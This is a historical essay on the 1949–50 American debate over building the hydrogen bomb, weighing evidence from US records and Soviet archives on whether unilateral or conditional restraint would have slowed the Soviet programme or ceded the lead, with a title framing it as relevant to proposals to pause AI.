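# Does holding back alone slow a rival or give away the lead? The hydrogen bomb decision, the Soviet archives and proposals to pause AI

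## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950 and the question it raises

Between September 1949 and January 1950 the United States government argued, almost entirely in secret, over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Nobody had built one or knew for certain that it was possible. The government's senior scientific advisers recommended against an all-out attempt, and most of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. President Harry Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead. The first large American test followed in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

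People have argued ever since about whether renouncing the weapon would have slowed the Soviet programme or handed the Soviet Union the lead, meaning the time one side has a capability before the other gets it. For four decades they lacked the Soviet half of the evidence. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books (1982) that only the American decision was "open to our close study". Soviet documents began to come out in the 1990s, and historians can now check many of the old claims about Moscow against what Soviet leaders and scientists knew and did.

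### The weapon

A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb gets a large share of its energy from fusing light ones. Americans in 1949 called the hydrogen bomb they were considering the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons work), estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because the radius of blast damage rises roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives a hundredfold increase in area. According to *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), the Super was to be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, about the same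 factor by which that bomb had exceeded the five-ton "blockbusters" of the Second World War. The Super's main fuel was cheap, and the committee saw no limit on its power except what an aircraft or a ship could carry.

American physicists had worked on the theory since 1942, mostly at low priority, without finding a workable design. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. It added that only a full test would settle whether a given design worked, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed. A successful test by one side is therefore important as an existence proof, because it shows the other side that a hydrogen bomb can be built, even if not how.

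### From the Soviet test to Truman's announcement

The Soviet Union exploded its first fission bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive air east of Kamchatka on 3 September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), and Truman (1949) told the public on 23 September. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, as the weapons physicist Herbert York pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). But many officials had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it, and they saw the test as a challenge they had to answer.

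The Atomic Energy Commission's first answer was to make more fission bombs. Lewis Strauss, one of its five commissioners, thought this was not enough. On 30 September he drafted a memorandum calling for a "quantum jump" to the Super. He sent it to the chairman, David Lilienthal, on 5 October and had lunch that day with Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's aide for national security. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that Souers then found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman was interested at once and wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

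Others also supported building the hydrogen bomb. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on 6 October to see Edward Teller, who had championed the bomb, known as the Super, for years. They then went to Washington, where on 10 October they had lunch with Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy. McMahon later sent Truman a 5,000-word brief supporting the project.

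The General Advisory Committee met over the last weekend of October under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of its nine members attended, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted a commitment never to build it, mainly because they thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military gain. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also opposed building it and wanted to invite other nations to make the same pledge. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the weapon. The committee still supported other nuclear weapons and some fusion research. Its report asked for more fissile material, more tactical atomic weapons and continued work on using small fusion reactions to improve fission bombs.

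The camps were also less fixed than they later looked. Oppenheimer wrote on 21 October that it "would be folly to oppose exploration of this weapon", nine days before he signed the majority's statement. Teller was the most consistent, but Galison and Bernstein found that most of the leading scientists changed position at least once between the war and 1949.

On 9 November Truman received the commissioners' own views in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow through secret channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the Super if that failed. All five accepted the same technical premises, including that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb in about the time the United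 States would need, and that American instruments would probably detect their first test. They disagreed chiefly about what the weapon would be worth and how the Soviet Union and everyone else would react.

Ten days later Truman handed the matter to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal. It met only twice. The first meeting was so stormy, in Bundy's account, that Acheson carried on by shuttling between the other two. Truman meanwhile made up his mind outside the committee. Johnson had sent him a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued for development, and by 19 January Truman was telling Acheson that it "made good sense". A senator had let the secret slip on television on 1 November, newspaper columnists were writing about it by mid-January, and Truman wanted to decide before a public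 debate forced him to act.

On 31 January the committee brought Truman a two-page recommendation. In a meeting that lasted seven minutes, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. (This account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, so the wording is second-hand.) The deliberately flat public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), said he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal of the same date, held among Truman's papers in the President's Secretary's Files, he asked the Commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible. A secret order in early March called for an all-out effort and removed any doubt left by the January wording.

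### The tests that followed

In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the two-stage design, which made bombs of many megatons possible (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Soviet designers found it in 1954. In between, the Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake, a single-stage bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion but could not be scaled up indefinitely.

| Date | Country | Test | Kind of bomb | Yield |
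|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet Union | First Soviet nuclear test | Fission | About 20 kilotons |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | Two-stage, experimental device | 10.4 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King | Fission | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake | Single-stage, part fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Two-stage, adaptable to aircraft | 15 megatons |
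| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage test | Two-stage | A few megatons |

Most of these figures are York's, and the Soviet yields are approximate. Mike's yield comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the 1949 figure is the usual estimate.

Much of the later argument depends on whether the Layer Cake counts as a hydrogen bomb. Counting it puts the American lead at nine months, which makes the race look very close and Truman's haste look wise, while counting only two-stage bombs puts the lead at three years. York took the second view, and pointed out that the Layer Cake was probably less powerful than King, which used no fusion. His measure seems better for judging the 1950 decision, because Truman's advisers were arguing about a weapon of almost unlimited power, and the Layer Cake was not that weapon. It did, however, show that Soviet scientists were working seriously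 on fusion.

### Two kinds of restraint

Unilateral restraint means holding back from developing or testing something without waiting for a rival to agree to do the same. The committee's majority proposed this when it asked for an "unqualified commitment". In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss called it unwise "to renounce, unilaterally," a weapon that an enemy could be expected to possess.

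Conditional restraint means holding back only for as long as the rival appears to hold back too. According to the committee's summary, some members wanted the American commitment to be "conditional on the response of the Soviet government". Such a policy requires a way to tell when the rival stops holding back, which is why Fermi and Rabi stressed that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test.

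Actual proposals did not always fall on one side. Smyth wanted to renounce the Super without tying the decision to any Soviet act, but he also wanted an early review if new negotiations failed. The conditional version received little consideration. The Atomic Energy Commission gave it one sentence in the body of its memorandum to Truman. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and no evidence that Acheson studied the idea.

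### What it would mean to slow a rival, or to cede the lead

There are at least three ways in which American restraint might have slowed the Soviet Union, and they call for different evidence.

Most obviously, American restraint could have slowed the Soviet program if Soviet leaders had chosen to hold back in return. If that was ever likely, there should be some trace of it in Moscow, such as a debate about whether to proceed or an interest in American offers.

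Restraint might also have reduced urgency. Leaders who would never agree to stop may still assign fewer people and accept later deadlines if they see no crash programme on the other side. Oppenheimer worried about the reverse, telling Alvarez and the physicist Robert Serber over lunch on 29 October that an American effort would likely cause the Soviet Union to make one as well. Testing this idea requires evidence of whether Soviet orders followed American moves and whether the people who gave them had those moves in mind.

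If the leader never does the work, its rival also has less to learn from. The side that is behind can learn through spies, public statements, debris from test explosions, and the proof from a successful test that the weapon is possible. Lacking this information could slow a programme even if its leaders had no interest in restraint and had not relaxed at all. To judge this effect, one has to know what Soviet designers received, when, and whether they could use it.

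Teller distinguished between preventing the hydrogen bomb and delaying it as early as October 1945. In a letter to Fermi that Galison and Bernstein quote, he wrote that if the bomb was possible, nobody could stop it, and the most anyone could do was "retard its completion by some years". He thought this was a reason to press on, but someone who valued those years of delay could see it as a reason to hold back.

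"Ceding the lead" also combines the claims that the rival goes on, that it arrives first, and that arriving first matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) asserted that an American renunciation would not stop development elsewhere, and that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable". Neither statement establishes that the Soviet Union would have got there first. That counterfactual depends partly on how quickly the United States could have restarted once it saw the Soviet programme advancing. In the seven-minute meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and the nods he received did not indicate when they could do so.

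Even if Stalin would have gone ahead anyway, American restraint could still have slowed the Soviet program. York assumed that Soviet leaders would have ignored American restraint and carried on exactly as they did until the Layer Cake test of August 1953. He still thought their two-stage bomb would probably have come some years later, because they would have lacked the "stimulus and information" that the American Mike test gave them. York was writing in 1975, long before the archives opened, and he may have overrated what Mike taught Soviet designers. But his general point, that a rival can refuse to reciprocate and still be slower than it would have been, holds whether or not he had the history right.

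American restraint can also slow the Soviet Union and still give it the lead, because delay and lead are measured by comparing different dates. The delay is the gap between the Soviet date with American restraint and the Soviet date without it, while the lead is the gap between the Soviet and American dates, both under restraint. In an invented example, the United States stops in 1950, the first Soviet two-stage test slips from 1955 to 1957, and the Americans, having restarted late, test in 1958. Restraint has then delayed the Soviet test by two years but given the Soviet Union a one-year lead. If the Americans test in 1956 instead, the Soviet delay is the same and the United States leads by one year, compared with its actual lead of three.

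## The case that restraint would have handed the lead to the Soviet Union

The officials who argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought that a Soviet Union with the only hydrogen bombs could defeat or coerce the United States, and that American restraint alone would not stop Stalin from pursuing the weapon. Many of their papers are in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary series.

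### Why a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable"

In a memorandum of 23 November 1949, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that American restraint would not change what Moscow did and that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable". Together these claims make a strong argument. If restraint has no effect on Moscow, the United States does better to build the bomb whether or not the Russians succeed. If they fail, it gains a weapon, and if they succeed, it avoids being the side without one. The only remaining objections are the expense and the morality of building it. The Chiefs thought the country could afford the bomb and that military needs "decisively outweigh" the moral objections.

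But this argument depends on the claim that American restraint would not stop Moscow, and the Chiefs offered no evidence for it. They were more cautious about Soviet abilities, writing that the weapon "may likewise be within the capability of the USSR". They also did not explain why a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable to a country with a growing stock of fission bombs.

Senator McMahon did explain it. McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a letter of November 1949, imagined an attacker dropping half a dozen Supers on its opponent's largest industrial areas. Hundreds of fission bombs would then be free to hit air and sea bases at the same time, and the victim would lose much of the force it needed to strike back. On his figures, a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles did the work of about 143 existing fission bombs. If Russia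 got the Super first, he wrote, catastrophe was "all but certain", whereas an America that got it first had "a chance of saving ourselves". (He did not want only to race. He also urged Truman to describe the weapon to the United Nations and press Moscow to accept international control.)

McMahon's opponents called the Super uniquely terrible and also said that ordinary atomic bombs could answer it. He thought this was a contradiction, but a weapon can be uniquely terrible and still do more damage than its owner has any use for. McMahon himself reported that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. In the joint memorandum of 9 November, which the series prints as *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949), all five commissioners accepted that by 1956 making Supers instead of more fission bombs might add little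 to the area the United States could destroy in retaliation. McMahon's argument is strongest for a different case, a Soviet surprise attack on large and crowded American cities.

Gordon Dean wrote in his statement attached to the same memorandum that renunciation would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly" and might also shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe. That loss of confidence could begin well before a Soviet hydrogen bomb existed.

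A later Defense Department memorandum, in the same State Department series, was more specific about the danger. Its author thought that around 100 hydrogen bombs that aircraft could readily deliver would have the greatest possible military significance, and that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians got them first. By this standard, a Soviet lead of a few months in testing would matter much less than a lead in usable weapons, which take longer to build.

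### Whether the United States could have caught up

The advocates' case also depended on timing, because a monopoly lasts only until the other side catches up. Strauss guessed in his memorandum of 25 November that the bomb might take about two years to develop. He added that the idea was more than six years old and the Soviets knew the principle, so "a Russian enterprise started some years ago may be well along to completion". The three commissioners who opposed the Super had already conceded part of this. They joined Strauss and Dean in telling Truman that, if the Russians made a great effort, the United States could be reasonably sure of keeping level only by "vigorous action now".

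McMahon raised the same worry about Fermi and Rabi's wish to rely on detecting a Soviet test. He asked what use the warning would be if the United States was already too far behind to get the weapon first. Strauss also worried that if the United States renounced the Super and then changed its mind during a crisis, Moscow might take the reversal as a declaration of hostile intent. This seems a serious problem for any policy of holding back until the rival moves, because the restart is likely to come at a tense moment.

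But if the United States could build the bomb in two years, it could presumably do so in the two years after a Soviet test, and the Soviet monopoly would be brief. Strauss therefore had to believe that Stalin would have exploited the gap, and he later wrote as if he believed it. If the Americans had begun only after a successful Russian test, he saw no reason to think they would have been "accorded time to equal their accomplishment". Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, called this conclusion "almost surely nonsense", relying on York's comparison of the two sides' tests. He still thought Truman had chosen correctly on the issue as his advisers presented it. He believed any president who renounced the weapon unilaterally would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through.

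It is hard to know what Stalin would have done with a monopoly. The historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* was the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, Holloway found no reference to plans for an unprovoked invasion in any Soviet document he saw, and concluded that Stalin did not expect war in the short term. That makes a sudden attack seem less likely. But Stalin feared that the Americans would use their atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, so he might well have tried to do the same with his own.

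Edward Teller thought the danger was greater because he did not think the bomb was especially hard to invent. He argued this in August 1952 in a secret reply to Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe considered the two-stage design a largely accidental discovery and thought it impossible to judge whether the Russians had made it too. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes both men. Teller answered that the design was "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had heard some of those ideas at a conference that Bethe did not attend. Teller wrote that it was "quite possible" that the Russians were far ahead. In 1954 he testified that if Los Alamos had put its best people on the problem, the United States would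 have had the bomb in 1947.

Teller was wrong about who was ahead. Gorelik, who mostly takes Teller's side, reports that Soviet scientists kept working on a version of the original American design until the end of 1953, nearly four years after the Americans had found it unworkable. Even so, the Soviets had the two-stage design in 1954. That speed fits Teller's opinion of the design's difficulty better than Bethe's, provided they reached it without help. If Teller was right that a capable team only had to look hard enough to find it, American restraint would have delayed the Soviets only slightly.

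Teller had personal reasons for expecting the worst of Stalin. In 1938 the Soviet Union jailed Lev Landau, a physicist Teller knew as an ardent communist. Teller later said this had pushed him towards seeing Stalin's system as not much better than Hitler's.

### Acheson, Truman and the power of example

Dean Acheson began with more sympathy for the case for restraint. In 1945 he had supported a direct approach to Moscow about the atomic bomb, and in 1946 he had helped design the American plan for international control. During the autumn of 1949 he talked at length with Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the General Advisory Committee. R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, recalled in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that after an hour and a half with Oppenheimer, Acheson said he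 had not understood a thing and asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?"

Arneson was recalling this decades later, and he had drafted the conclusions that went to Truman's committee, so he had a stake in the story. But Bundy, who regretted that nobody had explored a test ban, agreed with him on the main point. He wrote that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever produced "any solid reasons" for hoping that the Russians would follow an American example.

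Acheson and his staff did have some experience to go on. Arneson had spent two years with the American delegation at the United Nations while Soviet diplomats rejected the 1946 plan. He told Niel Johnson (1989), in the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Moscow would never have agreed to anything that opened its territory. He had also visited Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who wanted the United States to propose an "open world" to the Soviet Union, and asked what the chances were that the Soviets would accept. "There isn't a chance in the world," Bohr replied. (He wanted to make the offer anyway, for the embarrassment a refusal would cause them.)

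This is good evidence that Stalin would have refused inspectors, but weaker evidence about the pledge Fermi and Rabi had in mind, which required none. Nobody in Washington seems to have known much about Soviet fusion work. Bundy reports that Acheson's advisers all agreed the United States must assume the Russians were going ahead. That was a sensible assumption for planning, but it isn't evidence of what the Soviets were doing.

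Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Those around the table nodded, and he concluded "we have no choice" without asking whether the Russians would build the bomb if the Americans did not. He may have thought the answer obvious. His directive of the same day was less certain even about Soviet ability, referring to the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability." The directive opens the Federation of American Scientists' text of *NSC 68*, the strategy review Truman ordered along with the bomb.

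### Sakharov's answer

Andrei Sakharov invented the Layer Cake, had a leading part in the Soviet two-stage bomb, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 for his defence of human rights. In his *Memoirs* he considered what would have happened if the Americans had held back, and he sided with Teller. He wrote that Stalin, Lavrenty Beria (the secret police chief who ran the nuclear project) and the others in power already understood what the weapon could do and would not have abandoned it. In Gorelik's translation, they would have taken any American halt, temporary or permanent, for "a cunning, deceptive, distracting maneuver" or for "stupidity or weakness". Either way, they would have avoided the trap and moved at once to "use the stupidity of the enemy".

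Sakharov had no loyalty to Stalin by the time he wrote this. He also disagreed with Teller on other issues, opposing him over "clean" hydrogen bombs in 1958 and over missile defence in the 1980s. He knew part of the story at first hand, having joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb effort in June 1948, in a group under the physicist Igor Tamm. Within about two months he had the idea for the Layer Cake, so Soviet scientists were working on two designs more than a year before the American debate began. In early 1949 the project's managers proposed that he move to the secret weapons laboratory. He could not refuse the offer, which came from Beria personally, according to the biographical site sakharov.space.

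But Sakharov was 28 in 1949, a theorist with no part in Kremlin decisions, and Beria's system kept a good deal from him. According to Gorelik, he never learned that the rival Soviet design, which he had first been recruited to help with, came from the American Super. He also never learned that a detailed report from Fuchs in April 1948 had prompted Stalin to enlarge the effort that recruited him, or that in March 1949 Beria refused to let even Tamm see the intelligence. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* dates the writing of the *Memoirs* to between 1980 and 1986, while Gorelik dates this passage to 1989. Either way, Sakharov wrote it before the main Soviet documents came out.

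So Sakharov knew that the work had started early and that the men in charge wanted the bomb badly. He could only infer how they would have responded to an American renunciation, but his inference was unusually well informed. He spent twenty years in the weapons programme, and by 1962 he was sitting between Khrushchev and Brezhnev at a Kremlin banquet, according to *Patriotic Work*, Perutz's review of the *Memoirs*. Perutz found no sign that Sakharov ever asked whether it had been wise to give such weapons to such leaders. Sakharov's passage does not read like self-justification, since it portrays the rulers he had armed very harshly, though a man who had built the bomb might find it comforting to think the race unavoidable.

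Some independent evidence supports what he wrote about the trap. In 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report showing that a fission bomb was feasible. Beria suspected disinformation because the material from his British spies looked too good, Holloway explained in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). If Beria distrusted secrets stolen by his own agents, he is unlikely to have trusted an American president's announcement. Strauss had likewise told Truman in 1949 that he did not think a renunciation would "be credited in the Kremlin".

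Holloway's judgement of Stalin also supports this case. When the United States proposed international control in 1946, Stalin strongly suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent, and the 1995 review reports that he would have rejected the plan even without the clause that took away the Soviet veto. The situation in 1946 was different because only the United States had the bomb. But if the United States had renounced the Super in 1950, it would still have had a large lead in fission bombs, and Stalin could easily have seen the renunciation as another way to preserve that lead. Holloway finished his book before most of the Soviet documents appeared. He said in 2018 that they would change some things in it but not "the fundamental story".

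All this makes it very unlikely that Stalin would have held back in return. But as York pointed out, a rival that refuses to hold back can still be slowed. Sakharov's phrase about using the enemy's stupidity at once suggests that he expected Soviet leaders to remain just as urgent, but he did not consider how Soviet designers would have been affected by having no American work to learn from. The designers might also have been less motivated. Sakharov wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had thought their work necessary for "achieving a balance in the world", and if the United States had held back, they would have had less American power to balance.

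The same Soviet rulers could also show more urgency at some times than at others. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the fission project, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

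## The case for holding back, by example or on condition

The scientists who opposed the Super in October 1949 thought the United States would be safe without the weapon even if Stalin built it, so their case mostly did not depend on Soviet goodwill. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also thought the United States would find out if he built it. Both arguments are in the General Advisory Committee's report, completed on 30 October, which consists of findings that all eight members accepted and two annexes that give their differing views.

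### What the committee backed and what it opposed

Much of the report concerns ways to make more atomic bombs. The committee was dissatisfied with the output of fissile material, wanted urgent studies of new plants and low-grade ores, and told the Atomic Energy Commission not to reject a project merely because it was expensive. It also asked for a new source of neutrons, which could make tritium, a rare heavy form of hydrogen that could help to ignite a Super. A small amount of tritium could also go into a booster, a fission bomb in which neutrons from a little burning fusion fuel split more of the heavy nuclei. The committee "strongly" favoured the booster if a test planned for 1951 went well. Its majority wanted contractors to understand that the new reactors were not a step towards the Super. Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the members objected to one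 application of fusion but supported research on fusion itself.

As the committee understood the Super, a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of tritium and deuterium (a more common form of heavy hydrogen), and the mixture would ignite a large mass of deuterium alone. The members warned that it might take many tests to find a working model or to show that there was none, but they estimated better than even odds of success within five years. Some critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the difficulties to support his moral objections. York replied that the committee's estimate could hardly have been more favourable, given what anyone knew in 1949.

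The estimate came true, but the Americans succeeded with the two-stage design, three years after the committee met, and not with the original one. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, drew on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. It describes how calculations undermined the original design within months of Truman's decision. Igniting the deuterium would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed, and the burning would probably not spread. Making one kilogram of tritium also used neutrons that could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen fission bombs.

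All eight members hoped the world could avoid the Super and thought an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong "at the present moment". They wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They also wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement. Other countries could follow an example or join a pledge only if they heard of it, so any restraint meant to influence them needed such a statement. But Truman wanted to decide in secret, and Lilienthal privately doubted he would agree to announce anything.

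### Renouncing the weapon by example

James Conant wrote the majority's annex. Oppenheimer signed it with Caltech president Lee DuBridge, metallurgist Cyril Smith, and two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. Earlier that month, Conant had told Oppenheimer that the country would build the Super "over my dead body". Galison and Bernstein cite Lilienthal's opinion that without Conant the committee might well have favoured the weapon. Oppenheimer suggested to an interviewer in 1957 that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

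The six feared that a bomb with no limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide", and that even a few explosions might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. They also expected the weapon to turn foreign opinion against the United States, and they were partly right. After the Bravo test of March 1954 dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing crew, President Eisenhower worried aloud that the world would go on thinking Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He briefly considered halting tests, but his advisers opposed it and he kept the bomb.

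The annex deals with the Soviet Union in a few lines. To the objection that the Russians might succeed, the six answered that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". If the Russians ever used a Super, reprisals with the large American stock of fission bombs would be "comparably effective". If the six were right that building a Super would not deter the Russians, and the Joint Chiefs were right that American restraint would not stop them, Stalin's decision did not depend on Truman's. The dispute was then over whether the United States needed a Super once the Soviet Union had one.

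DuBridge compared the Super with fission bombs in a letter to Lilienthal in December. He estimated that a Super would destroy about a hundred times the area that a fission bomb did, but that some thirty fission bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissile material of about four fission bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. Building one Super would therefore mean giving up about eight fission bombs to do the work of thirty. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed. He conceded that one bomb was easier to deliver than thirty, but thought the bombers would need about the same escort.

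These figures support the claim about reprisals fairly well. They are weaker evidence against the Chiefs' argument, since a weapon that is two or three times cheaper is still worth having, and a single bomber that gets through air defences can destroy a city with it. They also don't show whether a Soviet Union with the only Supers could frighten America's allies. DuBridge noticed that the weapon favoured the Soviet Union in one respect, because a ship could carry a Super of any size into a harbour and the Soviet Union had far fewer important ports to lose. That suggests the United States would be worse off if both countries had the weapon than if neither did, which is a reason to seek an agreement as well as to abstain.

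The majority was less careful about Soviet prospects. The six gave an American programme better than even odds of success within five years, but wrote that it was "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade". The first Soviet two-stage test came six years and a few weeks later. The sentence was not strictly false, but it misled anyone who took comfort from it. Galison and Bernstein also note that the members never explained why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and then opposed it once others demanded a crash programme.

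The six wrote in their annex of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war" and of raising mankind's hopes, but they did not predict that Stalin would follow. Oppenheimer went further at lunch with Alvarez and Serber. By Alvarez's account, he said that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the United States did not. Oppenheimer never gave good grounds for believing this. To Senator McMahon, disarmament by example seemed like appeasement.

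But the majority's recommendation could be justified without that prediction. As Bundy reads him in The New York Review of Books, Conant disliked the Super at least as much because it was the wrong weapon as because it was immoral. He wanted conscription and larger conventional forces to replace the atomic monopoly the United States had just lost, and he feared that the Super would let the country neglect them. Someone who believes this has grounds to renounce the weapon whatever Moscow does. The risk is that fission bombs may not be enough. Unconditional renunciation does not provide for reversing course in that case, even after a Soviet test.

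The six also made an argument that did not depend on Soviet consent. They wrote that "mankind would be far better off not to have a demonstration" that the Super was feasible, at least until world opinion changed. In December the majority endorsed a memorandum by John Manley, the committee's secretary and the associate director of Los Alamos, who argued that American development would inevitably help the Soviet effort.

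### A pledge that instruments could check

Fermi and Rabi reached their position overnight. On the Saturday afternoon, according to Lilienthal's diary, Fermi thought the United States must explore and make the weapon, and could decide later whether to use it. Rabi disagreed with Conant. By Sunday, Fermi and Rabi were calling the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to tell the world that the United States thought it wrong to begin developing it, and to invite every nation to join a pledge not to develop or build such weapons.

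They expected the pledge to work "even without control machinery". The technical uncertainty that made the Super look like a poor investment also made it unusually easy to police. All eight members had agreed that nobody could be confident of a Super without exploding one, so a country that broke the pledge in earnest would have to test. The test would spread radioactive debris beyond that country's borders, as the first Soviet fission test had just done. The United States would keep its fission bombs, so it could retaliate while it considered what to do.

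This proposal differs from the majority's, although the two annexes share much of their moral language. The majority wanted the United States to abstain and hope to set an example, while Fermi and Rabi wanted it to make an offer whose refusal would be public and whose breach could probably be detected from outside the country. Their proposal did not depend on trusting Stalin or on the inspectors that Moscow had rejected along with the American plan of 1946. Karl Compton, who chaired the Defense Department's research board, told Truman that the Soviets could not be trusted and that abstaining without inspection was foolish. This was a good objection to the majority's proposal, but to rebut Fermi and Rabi he would also have needed a reason to doubt that American instruments could detect a breach.

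But their annex is vague about what should happen if Moscow refused or cheated. York thought they had only "loosely coupled" the American renunciation to the pledge. The condition is clearest in the part of the report that all eight accepted, where some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. A later review in The New York Review of Books interpreted the proposal to mean that the United States would develop the bomb only if the attempt at agreement failed. Galison and Bernstein read Fermi in much the same way, and complain that he and Rabi never said why a Soviet Super would make an American one necessary. But the annex ends by calling the fission stockpile an adequate military answer to the "production or use" of a Super, which suggests that a Soviet Super would not make an American one necessary.

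The threat to resume gives a conditional offer its force. Stalin would have had more reason to accept if he had expected the United States to build a hydrogen bomb after a refusal. Fermi and Rabi had one weekend to write, and they left that threat implicit.

Oppenheimer seems to have understood their idea and thought it politically hopeless. That autumn he warned George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, that any arms-control plan looser than the 1946 one would provoke too much dissent to win approval in time. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all helped write the 1946 plan, and they knew how dangerous it was to look soft on inspection. Bundy wondered whether Oppenheimer had backed flat opposition because he thought only an uncompromising position would work. He also suspected that disgust with the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss had pushed Oppenheimer to take an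 extreme position.

The public may have been more open to the attempt than they feared. A poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement found 73 per cent in favour of his decision and 18 per cent against. Galison and Bernstein note that about half the respondents would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

The conditional idea came back in 1952, when the United States had a promising design and a date for testing it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, became convinced that the first true thermonuclear explosion would end the last chance to keep the world free of such weapons. He respected the secrecy rules and argued privately, reaching Acheson but not Truman.

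Bush also sat on a panel that Acheson had convened to study disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list its other members as Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. They met privately on 6 May and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), accepted Oppenheimer as chairman, agreed to seek McGeorge Bundy as their executive secretary, and broadened their terms of reference.

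Acheson had not expected the panel to oppose testing. Galison and Bernstein report that it tried to prevent the test planned for that autumn and to bar all thermonuclear testing. Its members argued that nobody could develop the hydrogen bomb without tests, that the United States would be safer if nobody did, and that an agreement might still be possible before the first explosion. They also worried about what the explosion would reveal. Oppenheimer later said they had thought the Soviets "would get a lot of information out of it", and Bush said the test would help the Russian programme. Hirsch and Mathews take both remarks to refer to the radioactive debris. If Oppenheimer and Bush were right, postponing the test would have slowed the Soviet Union for as long as the delay lasted, even if Moscow rejected every offer.

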